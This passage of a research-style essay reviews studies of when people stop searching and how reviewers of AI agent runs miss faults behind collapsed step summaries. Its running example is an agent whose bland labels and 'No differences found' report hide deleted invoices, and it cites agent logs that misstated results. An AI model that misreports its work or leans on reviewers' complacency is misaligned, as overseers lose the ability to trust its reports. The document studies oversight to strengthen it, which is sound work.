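SNIF-ACT's users stop when the numbers tip. Another line of research asks people why they stopped. Nickles and colleagues proposed four rules in 1995, and Browne and colleagues later added a fifth, the single criterion. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, define all five, and each could end the accountant's review:

| Rule | The search ends when | The accountant's reasoning |
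|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Every item on a list made beforehand has an answer | I wanted to know that it read the invoices and compared the totals, and it did both. |
| Single criterion | There is enough information on one point | All I care about is unmatched items, and step 9 covers those. |
| Magnitude threshold | The amount of information feels like enough | I've opened two steps and both were fine. That will do for a routine quarter. |
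| Difference threshold | New information stops adding anything | The last three labels were all about tidying up, and so will the next one be. |
| Representational stability | The overall picture stops changing | It looked like an ordinary reconciliation after step 3, and it still does. |

None of this is silly, and all of it ends with five invoices missing from the books.

People use different rules to decide when to stop searching, depending on the task. Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe (2007) asked 115 students to search for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield, which they then had to draw from memory, and to explain afterwards why they had stopped each search. For the television and the job, about 55% stopped after working through a mental list. For the map, where few could have known in advance what they needed, 49% stopped when they felt they had enough information and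 20% when their mental picture of the battlefield stopped changing. Gerhart and Windsor repeated the experiment with 124 students and found a similar pattern, with 57% stopping the map search when they felt they had enough. The classification is rough, since their three coders agreed only moderately at first and people's accounts of their own decisions may be wrong.

Checking an agent's run for anything that might be wrong is more like the battlefield task than the television task. If the pattern holds, most reviewers without a checklist will stop when they feel they have seen enough, and that feeling may not change even if the books are cleaner or step 7 is riskier. A checklist would move them toward the mental-list rule, but the result would depend on what the list includes. Asking whether the number of invoice files equals the number of rows would catch the fault, while asking whether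 the agent compared the totals would not.

Older rules from library research are based on the searcher's patience rather than knowledge. The frustration point rule says that a searcher stops after a certain number of irrelevant documents, while the satisfaction rule uses the number of relevant ones. In *Searching and Stopping*, Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues (2015) turned several such rules into programs and compared them with the behavior of 48 real searchers. Rules based on frustration came closest to matching when people abandoned a list of results, though stopping after 13 results, whatever they contained, also did well.

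When the searchers Maxwell and colleagues studied got frustrated, they could type a new query. An accountant reviewing an agent's run who loses patience after six dull labels can usually only approve or reject it, and dull labels don't justify rejecting it.

### When targets are rare

How long people keep searching also depends on how often there is anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners use. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

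*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Their standard of evidence shifted toward "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from everything else. The largest shifts tended to come from small studies, so the average may be too high. Most of the rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, a range that includes the accountant's assumed 2% of faulty steps.

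People also quit sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses to incomplete search, in which the person answers "absent" without having looked at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention instead. If the accountant applied a higher standard of evidence, the label "Deleted 43 invoice rows as duplicates" would no longer seem odd enough to open. If the accountant quit sooner or drifted off, they would never properly read it.

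Fleck and Mitroff challenged the effect early, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people often noticed rare targets but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They had 20 people look for tools among other objects, with tools in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Without a chance to correct themselves, people missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools, respectively. People who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically detectable. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that the effect mattered in radiology, where doctors spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image instead of under three.

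*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) later found what looks like the same effect in hospital radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the session. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, but it seems unlikely that the radiologists tried harder for a study than for patients they believed were real.

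These results complicate the opening rule for collapsed summaries because it treats *d*, the chance of spotting a fault in an open step, as independent of *p*, the chance that a fault is there. In the mammography study, *d* was 88% when cancer was common and 70% when it was rare. With those figures in the invoice example, and an hour lost per missed fault, the break-even chance of a fault rises from 1.9% to 2.4%. A step with a 2% chance of a fault would then be worth opening only for a reviewer who expected faults.

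Some of this caution is reasonable. When faults are rarer, the same odd-looking label is more likely to be a false alarm, so it makes sense to demand more evidence. Evans and colleagues make the same point using flying saucers as an example. But the habit doesn't adjust to how much harm a missed fault would do, and preventing that harm is the reason for having a reviewer.

It is hard to predict how strongly reviewers of agents would show the effect, because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that nothing had been there. In some tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was correct, which should weaken the effect. But an accountant who approves thirty runs and hears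 no complaints may take the silence as confirmation that all thirty approvals were correct.

### After the first find

Finding something can also end a search early. A radiologist who has found one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss another, a problem radiologists have long called satisfaction of search. Psychologists now tend to call these errors "subsequent search misses", because stopping too soon is only one possible cause. Dealing with the first target may also take up attention or memory needed for the rest of the search. Psychologists measure the effect by comparing how often people find a target on its own with how often they find it after finding another.

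Finding one target doesn't always make people worse at finding a second. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* (2022) reports two experiments in which this effect did not appear, one of them with the standard design for producing it. People did miss targets more often when the experimenters had described only the category than when they could picture the target exactly.

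Suppose the agent in the invoice run had also left a supplier out of its report. The accountant notices the gap, sends the run back, sees the supplier in the corrected report and approves it, without anyone having looked at step 7. If faults tend to cluster, finding one is a reason to open more steps, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed, but a reviewer who feels the job is done after the first find will stop looking.

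### Looking for something nobody has described

Nearly all of SNIF-ACT's accurate predictions are about people with a specific question. Someone looking for the 2002 holiday schedule, for example, can name it beforehand and will recognize it on sight. Fu and Pirolli acknowledge that their model assumes such a goal and can't directly handle vaguer ones.

A reviewer wants to know whether anything is wrong, and that question contains hardly any words to match against a label. The calculation for step 7 avoided this problem by including "missing" among the accountant's goal words. Without it, the accountant might use words from the original request, such as "invoices", "ledger" and "match". In the model, a link that repeats a goal word has especially strong scent, so the most attractive label would then be step 8, "Matched invoices to ledger entries". The accountant would open it and find every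 remaining invoice correctly matched.

Baggage screening and mammography are closer to reviewing, since "nothing there" can be the right answer. They differ from it in that screeners have learned what a knife looks like, and any knife present is in the image in front of them. Each kind of target is also rarer than targets overall. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* drew on millions of trials from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A specific fault in agent runs, such as deleting repeat orders as duplicates, may be just as rare, even if a fifth of all runs contain some fault.

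Practice on known faults may not help much with unfamiliar ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) added trials with known targets to a search for rare letters and told people afterwards how they had done. People missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit for a given letter depended on how often the added trials had contained it.

The search also ends differently. In both SNIF-ACT and MESA, a rival model by Miller and Remington that Fu and Pirolli describe, a simulated user who finds nothing promising has reason to keep searching. SNIF-ACT's user can read on, click or go back, but cannot declare that there is nothing to find. If all twelve labels are equally unpromising and earlier pages were no better, going back has a utility of −5 throughout, so the user keeps reading or clicks something. MESA's user clicks the first link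 above a threshold. If it reaches the bottom of the page without finding one, it can lower the threshold and read the page again.

When reviewers find no faults, they are relieved and feel that the review is finished. How much that result should reassure them depends on how likely the search was to find a fault. With the 2% chance of a fault per step assumed earlier, 78.5% of runs have no faults. If skimming the labels would expose one faulty run in ten, finding nothing raises the probability that a run has no faults only to about 80%. If a careful look inside the steps would expose eight in ten, finding nothing raises it to about 95%.

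## How often people open hidden content or read past the first results

The less of a run a reviewer has checked, the less reassuring it is that they found nothing wrong, so it matters how far people usually look. There are good records of this from search engines, Wikipedia and online shops, some covering millions of visits. The percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted, so they are easy to misread.

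In *Using Information Scent and Need for Cognition to Understand Online Search Behavior*, Wu, Kelly and Sud (2014) gave 47 university employees six search tasks each. Participants went on to the second page of results after 21% of their queries, but they did so at least once in 41% of the tasks, and 74% of them did so at some point in the experiment. The rate depends on whether it is counted per query, per task or per person, so the low rate per query doesn't mean that few people ever look at page two.

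### The pull of the first result

People favor results near the top of a page, and not only because those results are better. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked searchers' eyes and compared their clicks with separate judgments of each result's relevance. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased".

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tested for this bias by changing the order of Google's results. They gave college students ten search tasks each, showing some the original order, some the first two results swapped, and some the whole page reversed. The students tended to choose links near the top even when their accompanying text was less relevant. When the order was bad, they examined the results more closely but still succeeded less often. The title of a later eye-tracking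 study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (2018), gives its main finding. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that people whose target was low on the first page searched longer and found it less often.

Trusting the top results is mostly reasonable with a search engine, which puts the results it rates best first. A list of steps usually follows the order in which the agent worked, so there is no special reason to focus on its first lines. A reviewer who keeps the habit from searching will look most closely at early steps such as "Planned the reconciliation".

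The experiment by Wu and colleagues separates the number of relevant results from their position. Whatever participants typed, their first three queries in each task returned pages prepared in advance, with a known number of relevant results in known positions. The table shows how often participants left a page without clicking, and how often they ended the task there without going to another page or typing another query.

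| Relevant results among the ten on the page | Left without clicking | Ended the task |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 only | 42% | 1% |
| Positions 1 to 3 | 13% | 10% |
| Positions 1 to 5 | 2% | 28% |
| Positions 1, 2, 5 and 8 | 10% | 23% |
| Positions 1 to 4 | 12% | 25% |
| Positions 4 to 7 | 20% | 14% |

When the first page had five relevant results instead of one, people spent about twice as long on the results, opened more of them, and were much more likely to stop for good afterwards. This is what satisficing would predict, because people who had found enough had no reason to go on.

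The last three rows all have four relevant results. When three useless results came first, 20% of people left without clicking. Fewer left when the good results started at the top, even on the page with only three good results. So what precedes a good item can cause people to leave without opening it, as in Fu and Pirolli's model.

Still, four in five people clicked something after three useless results, though they were in a laboratory and had agreed to collect useful pages for $20. Wu and colleagues had also chosen results whose text made it clear whether the page behind them was relevant, and 98% of the documents people opened were relevant. The accountant who reads "Cleaned up invoice data" can't tell whether the steps behind it are relevant.

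Wu and colleagues found that participants who scored higher on a standard questionnaire about enjoying thinking went to the second page of search results less often, though the correlation was modest. They had expected that such people might prefer to put their effort into a better query. Recruiting reviewers who enjoy thinking may therefore not get more of them to read past the top level.

### An answer above the links

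Google now puts an AI-generated summary with links to sources above many of its search results. This is one of the closest parallels on the web to an agent's final result, which also gives the reader an answer before the evidence.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 US adults, who made about 69,000 different Google searches in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when the page had an AI summary, compared with 15% when it didn't. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits, though 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.

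The summary may not have caused all of the difference in clicks. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a question often wants a fact that a sentence can supply, while someone who types a shop's name probably wants its website. An experiment that showed or hid the summary at random would measure how much of the difference the summary caused. Pew Research Center also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people had probably seen a different page in March.

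The 1% describes what people did with the sources and doesn't depend on that comparison. But it includes many visits in which people had no reason to check a source. After about two-thirds of all searches in the study, with or without a summary, people kept searching Google or left for a site that wasn't among the results.

### A few openings per thousand

People open hidden or linked details on other websites at similarly low rates. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over four weeks in 2019. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the software's license agreement. Most of those shoppers read only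 a small part of it.

The table also includes 2013 figures on browser security warnings. Its license figures come from a 2009 draft by Bakos and colleagues, which covered 66 companies and broke the rate down in more detail.

| What people could open | How often they did | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| A source cited in a Wikipedia article | 0.29% | article views |
| A preview of a Wikipedia footnote, by resting the mouse on it | 1.4% | article views on computers |
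| A software license | 0.05% | visits to software sellers |
| A software license | 0.17% | shoppers who started to pay, counted over a month |
| "Help me understand" on a Chrome warning about a website's security certificate | 1.6% | warnings shown |
| "View Certificate" in Firefox | 3% | openings of the dialog for bypassing such a warning |

The two license figures come from the same data but differ by a factor of more than three. Many visitors to a software company's website are looking for a manual or help with a product they already own, and counting them lowers the rate. Counting only people who started to pay excludes those visitors, but only six of the remaining 3,534 people opened a license. One more would have raised the rate to 0.20%.

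Wikipedia's figures vary even more. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), an overview of research on how people read Wikipedia, reports more than 14 million clicks on references in a month. Those clicks came from about one article view in 300, and 93% of the web addresses that Wikipedia cited got no clicks that month. The click rate also depends on how it is averaged. On computers, Piccardi and colleagues found a rate of 0.56% when they weighted every view equally and 1.1% when they weighted every article equally. In the second average, an article with two views and one click has a rate of 50% and counts as much as an article with a million views.

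The 3% figure for Firefox leaves out everyone who turned back at the warning, because people reached that dialog only after deciding to proceed. In the same data, Firefox showed the warning about 11,000 times, and nobody clicked its "Technical Details" link.

Readers seem to look at details more often when it takes less effort. On computers, Wikipedia readers previewed a footnote about two and a half times as often as they clicked through to a source. They were also much more likely to click a source after clicking a footnote number, which leads to the full reference at the bottom of the page. They did so 34% of the time. This must be partly because people who click a footnote are already interested in it, but it still suggests that most readers of a summary with several levels stop at the first one. The pattern disappeared on phones, where only 0.5% of footnote clicks led directly to a click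 on the source.

Most of the effort of reading a license comes after the click. The median reader in the 2009 draft kept the license open for 29 seconds, but the average license would have taken at least eight minutes to read. McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that privacy policies on popular websites take about ten minutes each. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a license more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. A bigger arrow beside step 7 might also make little difference if the accountant expects a screenful of code behind it.

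### Short privacy notices with the full text behind them

To find out whether people missed anything, researchers have to ask them a question whose answer may be in the hidden content and check their replies, because opening rates alone don't measure this.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) examined layered privacy notices, which work much like a collapsed run. The reader first sees a one-screen overview with standard headings and a link to the company's full policy. The company writes both layers, just as an agent often writes the labels for its own steps.

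The researchers recruited 749 participants online and showed each of them one company's policy, either as the full text straight away, in the layered version, or as a standardized report. They replaced the company's name with "Acme" and asked four scored questions about its practices, such as whether it could use customers' phone numbers for telemarketing. All participants entered a lottery for $75 gift certificates.

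Only three of the six companies had a layered version: Microsoft, IBM and the publisher O'Reilly. The researchers wrote O'Reilly's version themselves from published guidelines. The table compares the layered versions with the same companies' full policies. Each figure is a simple average across the three companies, with roughly 50 people for each company and format.

| Question | Correct, full policy | Correct, layered | Minutes, full policy | Minutes, layered |
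|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the website use cookies? | 94% | 78% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Is there a link to a form for leaving the email marketing list? | 52% | 43% | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Can the company share your email address for marketing? | 55% | 57% | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Can it use your phone number for telemarketing? | 36% | 28% | 7.1 | 5.9 |

People with the layered version were faster on three of the questions and less accurate on three. On the telemarketing question, they scored slightly below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three answers. On the email sharing question, the differences between formats were small enough to be chance.

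The cookie question was easy to answer from the full policies, which all mention cookies explicitly. IBM's short layer mentioned only that visitors could turn cookies off in their browser, so readers had to infer that the site used them or open the full policy. Of those who saw IBM's layered version, 69% answered correctly, compared with 86% of those who saw its full policy.

The question about leaving the email list shows how much depends on what the top layer contains. O'Reilly's short layer included the instructions for leaving the list, and 92% of its readers answered correctly in an average of 2.2 minutes. The full policy did no better, at 93%, and took 3.4 minutes. Microsoft's short layer also had a link to the right form, but introduced it only with the words "Or use our Web form". Readers had to follow the link to find out what the form was for, and 18% answered correctly. That link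 has the same weakness as the label of step 7. (The averages for this question are less reliable than the others, because the correct answer for Microsoft was "yes" in the layered version and "no" in the full policy, which had no such link.)

McDonald and colleagues inferred from wrong answers that few people went past the short layer to the full policy. Wrong answers are weaker evidence of this than a record of clicks, since people can open the full policy and still misunderstand it. Most people who started with the full policy misunderstood what it said about telemarketing.

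The scores still give a rough minimum for how many people stopped at the short layer. On telemarketing, 41% of people with Microsoft's full policy answered correctly, compared with 16% of those with its layered version. If people who opened the full policy from the short layer also had a 41% chance of answering correctly, then at most 39% of the layered group opened it, because 39% of 41% is 16%. That limit holds even if everyone who stayed on the short layer was wrong, so at least six in ten stopped there. The same calculation gives a minimum of only about two in ten for IBM, and it gives no minimum for O'Reilly, because people did better with the layered version than with the full one. The groups were small, so the Microsoft figure could be well off. It also counts "the policy does not say" as wrong, although that answer may have been a fair description of the short layer.

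People don't seem to have noticed what they were missing. They rated the layered notices easier to understand than the other two formats, and were about equally confident in their understanding of all three. An accountant who leaves all twelve steps closed could likewise feel well informed.

People took longer to establish that something was absent than to find something that was there. They needed 9.3 minutes on average to answer the email-list question from Microsoft's full policy, which had no link, and 3.4 minutes from O'Reilly's, which had one. McDonald and colleagues suspect that people reread the policies without links to make sure they hadn't overlooked one. Reviewers face the same problem whenever a run has no faults, because no single part of the run can show them that.

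On the web, the standardized report showed the most important points at the top and let people expand the rest. The researchers had found in earlier tests that people rarely expanded it, so for this study they put everything on one page. Across all six companies, 61% of the report's readers answered correctly about telemarketing, compared with 39% for the full policies. The report also had to state directly whether the company used telemarketing, so showing everything on one page doesn't fully explain the difference.

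### When leaving details closed makes sense

A low opening rate can mean that people already have what they need. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather and sees the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click anything. Search researchers call leaving without clicking in such cases *good abandonment*.

Some of the low rates above fit this description. Piccardi and colleagues compared short and long Wikipedia articles matched on topic, popularity and number of references. Readers clicked sources more often in the short articles (0.68% of views for the average article) than in the long ones (0.27%). The researchers also looked at 120,000 articles that had grown over about six months without much change in popularity, and readers clicked sources less often once the articles were longer. The researchers' explanation is that people go to the sources when the article doesn't tell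 them enough. It is also possible that fewer readers reach the list of references in a long article because it is further down the page.

The browser warnings are another case where people could respond to the top level without opening more. Chrome users hardly ever clicked "Help me understand", but they didn't treat all warnings alike. They continued to the website after 82% of warnings about a certificate from an unknown issuer and 57% of warnings about an expired one. The short explanation on the warning page differed between the two, so at least some people probably read it and took it into account.

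Under the opening rule described earlier, most shoppers would leave licenses closed. A dispute over the terms is unlikely, the shopper can't change them, and reading them takes longer than a typical visit. The effort of clicking hardly affects the decision.

But people also leave without clicking when they haven't found the answer. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 42% left without clicking when the page had a single good result, and most of them must have given up on the page, since hardly anyone ended the task there. Click records can't distinguish these people from those who found the answer on the page or wrongly thought they had, as many readers of the layered notices did.

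People can't always tell which of these applies to them. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Dostert and Kelly in which searchers stopped when they believed they had found most of the relevant information, but they had found between 51% and 60% of it. So when people say a summary told them everything they needed, it shows that they were satisfied, but someone still has to check whether they got the answer right.

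For the invoice run, the objection depends on what the accountant needs from the top level. The accountant has to decide whether the agent's conclusion is right. "No differences found" fully states that conclusion but is poor evidence that it is right. Some top levels contain better evidence. If the final result gave the number of invoice files and the number of rows compared with the ledger, the accountant would see that the two numbers didn't match and could send the run back without opening any steps. That would be good abandonment, even with an opening rate of zero.

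### From website visitors to a paid reviewer

None of these figures predicts how many steps a reviewer will open. A Wikipedia reader doesn't have to judge the article and may face a hundred references. The accountant is responsible for the books and has only twelve steps, each about a minute's work, so a rate as low as one step in 300 would be surprising.

Website visitors can also rely on each other in a way that reviewers can't. Wikipedia's editors check sources on behalf of everyone who reads the article. For licenses, some legal scholars have argued that a minority of careful readers protects all the other buyers, because companies don't want to lose those readers' business. Bakos and colleagues tested this idea. They mention an earlier theoretical example in which the careful minority has to be 20% to 30% of buyers, and the share they found was more than a hundred times smaller. Still,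 a shopper who skips the license has the excuse that somebody else might read it. A run often has only one reviewer, so if the accountant doesn't open step 7, probably nobody will.

The effect of position is more likely to carry over to reviewers of agent runs, because it depends on how people go through a list and not on whether they are paid to. But a reviewer can read twelve labels in less than a minute, so order should matter less than it does with ten search results and their descriptions. It would matter more in a run with 200 steps.

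The layered notices are the best comparison here because participants had specific questions to answer and the full text was a click away. They spent several minutes on the harder questions, so they weren't just clicking through. But a wrong answer had no consequences for them, and an accountant who could lose a client over unpaid invoices may well read further. The accountant also has a harder task, though, because he has no specific question to answer. The participants knew exactly what they were looking for, so they could notice that the short layer didn't mention telemarketing.

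Paid, accountable people don't always search thoroughly either. The radiologists in the mammogram study described earlier missed 30% of cancers, even with the whole image in front of them.

Anyone who measures opening rates in agent reviews will have to choose a denominator, as the web researchers did. Suppose ten reviewers each check ten runs of twelve steps, or 1,200 steps in all. Together they open 30 steps, each in a different run, and every reviewer opens at least one. The opening rate is then 2.5% of steps, 30% of runs or 100% of reviewers, and a company could truthfully report any of these.

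If 2% of the steps are faulty, there are 24 faulty steps. Reviewers who chose their 30 steps at random would open 0.6 faulty ones on average. If the labels pointed to the faulty steps, reviewers could open 12 of the 24 in the same 30 openings, and all three opening rates would stay the same. To distinguish these cases, the company would have to know which steps were faulty and count how many of them reviewers opened.

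## What reviewers of AI agents do when a summary looks fine

The number of steps reviewers open does not determine whether they judge a run correctly. Research on reviewers of AI agents has mostly measured their verdicts, by asking people to look at a finished run, say whether its result is correct and explain why. The most detailed evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who ran three studies on Magentic-UI, the browser agent with collapsible plan steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

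### Looking deeper when something seems wrong

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to switch between tasks as a busy user would. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and work out how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Although participants could step in and try again, the outcome was wrong in one of nine completed pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts, and ten of twelve aquarium attempts.

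The aquarium answer is a dollar amount, which looks equally plausible whether or not the agent found all the prices. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Nobody discovered the assumption by reviewing the finished run.

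Participants' checking habits help explain this. Four focused on the final result, and another four checked further only when something in the output looked wrong or unlikely. One of them described the summary as a first inspection, after which "I can click into it if I see signs of inaccuracy". This is a sensible way to save time if faults are visible in the summary, but in the invoice run the fault removed the signs that would have prompted a closer check.

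Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, heard similar accounts when they interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use coding agents almost every day. One had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000. Another found a single incorrect condition that invalidated a whole experiment, but only because an expert could tell the result looked suspicious. People eventually found these faults, but interviews can't measure how many others produced normal-looking results and remain undetected.

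Some participants in the Magentic-UI study noticed a problem but didn't pursue it. One saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another, in a clear case of satisficing, saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough".

The one failed pizza order had a different cause. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two. Opening a step may give a reviewer only a longer version of the agent's own account, as it did here.

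### When the steps seem reasonable

In the second study, participants imagined that they had come back to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say that there was too little information to tell. Eight of the twelve had taken part in the first study. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
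- A citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

The flowchart and the specification also linked to screenshots, and the agent's full record stayed on the right of the screen. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

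| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart is the most like a list of step labels, and people did worst with it when the answer was wrong. But the evidence for this ranking is weak. The flowchart and the specification differ by only six verdicts, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and about 45% to 81% for the specification, treating each verdict as independent). More participants wouldn't have ruled out the possibility that the flowchart simply had harder wrong answers to catch, because each summary came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers.

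Six of the twelve people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

The accountant would probably defend approving the invoice run this way. The twelve labels describe almost exactly what a careful bookkeeper would do, so they are good evidence that the agent had a sound plan. But the agent carried out one part of the plan wrongly, and a list of sensible steps is little evidence of how well each was done. Suh and colleagues interviewed an engineer who had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan and only later found an implementation error that affected the result.

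In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe a related problem in science. A published paper may say that researchers "cleaned the data", which can hide judgments about which measurements counted as errors. Readers accept the phrase because cleaning data is a normal part of the job. The same familiarity makes reviewers more likely to accept "Cleaned up invoice data".

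Judging the process can still help. Five participants cited a reasonable process when they correctly accepted an answer, and six used the process to find errors or gaps. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the task required. A strange process is strong evidence of a fault, while a reasonable one is only weak evidence that there is none.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the steps look odd in 30% of faulty runs and 2% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 15. They then look reasonable in 70% of faulty runs and 98% of sound ones, a ratio of about 0.71. Starting from the 21.5% fault rate in the earlier example, odd-looking steps would raise the probability of a fault to about 80%, but reasonable-looking steps would lower it only to about 16%. The accountant is therefore right to feel reassured by the labels, but only somewhat.

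Four participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing out that the summary showed supporting evidence. Five skipped some of the screenshots when a point had several, and six believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

The full record was always on the screen, but only half of the participants used its text. They turned to it eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Those 14 uses account for at most 13% of the 105 verdicts. This is the closest figure in these studies to a rate of opening the full record, although participants only had to look across the screen to see it.

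Participants seem to have recognized that the original Magentic-UI display was useful for checking answers. Eight of them ranked it and the three summaries by how well each would help them check an answer, and the original came first on average. When all twelve participants ranked the same four by preference, the original came last.

### Faster, but more confident in wrong answers

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

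| | Original display | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by how much the results typically vary. On the researchers' scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the new interface could help a good deal or do harm. The interval for speed also includes zero. Only the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence excludes zero, and it barely does.

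The averages imply that the new interface did not help people find more wrong answers, since they caught 13 of the 24 with either display. The whole gain of four percentage points came from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display but accepted with the new interface.

The new interface made reviewers' confidence a worse guide to whether the answers they accepted were right. With the original display, their confidence averaged 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so their doubts were partly justified. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. If a company had asked these reviewers to flag any approval they were unsure about, it would have received some useful warnings with the original display and none with the new interface. The averages for wrong answers come from only 11 acceptances per interface, and some people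 contributed more than one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks misled participants. The researchers had added the marks by hand but followed the agent's record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a check mark. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Nine verified calculations, and people who did such checks often missed errors in another part of the process. In the invoice run, the accountant could recalculate every supplier total in step 10, find them all correct, and still miss an error elsewhere.

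A review that catches 13 of 24 wrong answers still has some value. In the invoice example, catching faulty runs at that rate would raise the share of approved runs that are sound from 78.5% to about 89%. The real gain may be smaller. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Wrong answers were also common in the study, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

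Agents have improved since these studies, the second of which used runs by GPT-4o and the third GPT-5. With fewer faults, approving a run without checking it is safer on average, but the remaining faults are no easier to find. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice.

### Options that were in the log all along

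In the Magentic-UI studies, people could have missed a fault because the summary left it out. Suh and colleagues instead compared two interfaces that contained the same information. Their system, Atlas, is a workspace for researchers who leave an agent to search the literature, form hypotheses and run experiments. It displays the run as a tree whose branches include the options the agent rejected or put off.

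Before the experiment, Suh and colleagues asked the 14 participants how they usually review what agents produce. Participants could name several habits.

| Habit | Participants, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Skim, and prioritize what looks important | 13 |
| Ask the agent follow-up questions | 12 |
| Compare the results with the original goal | 7 |
| Read the output from beginning to end | 2 |
| Ask a colleague to check the work | 1 |

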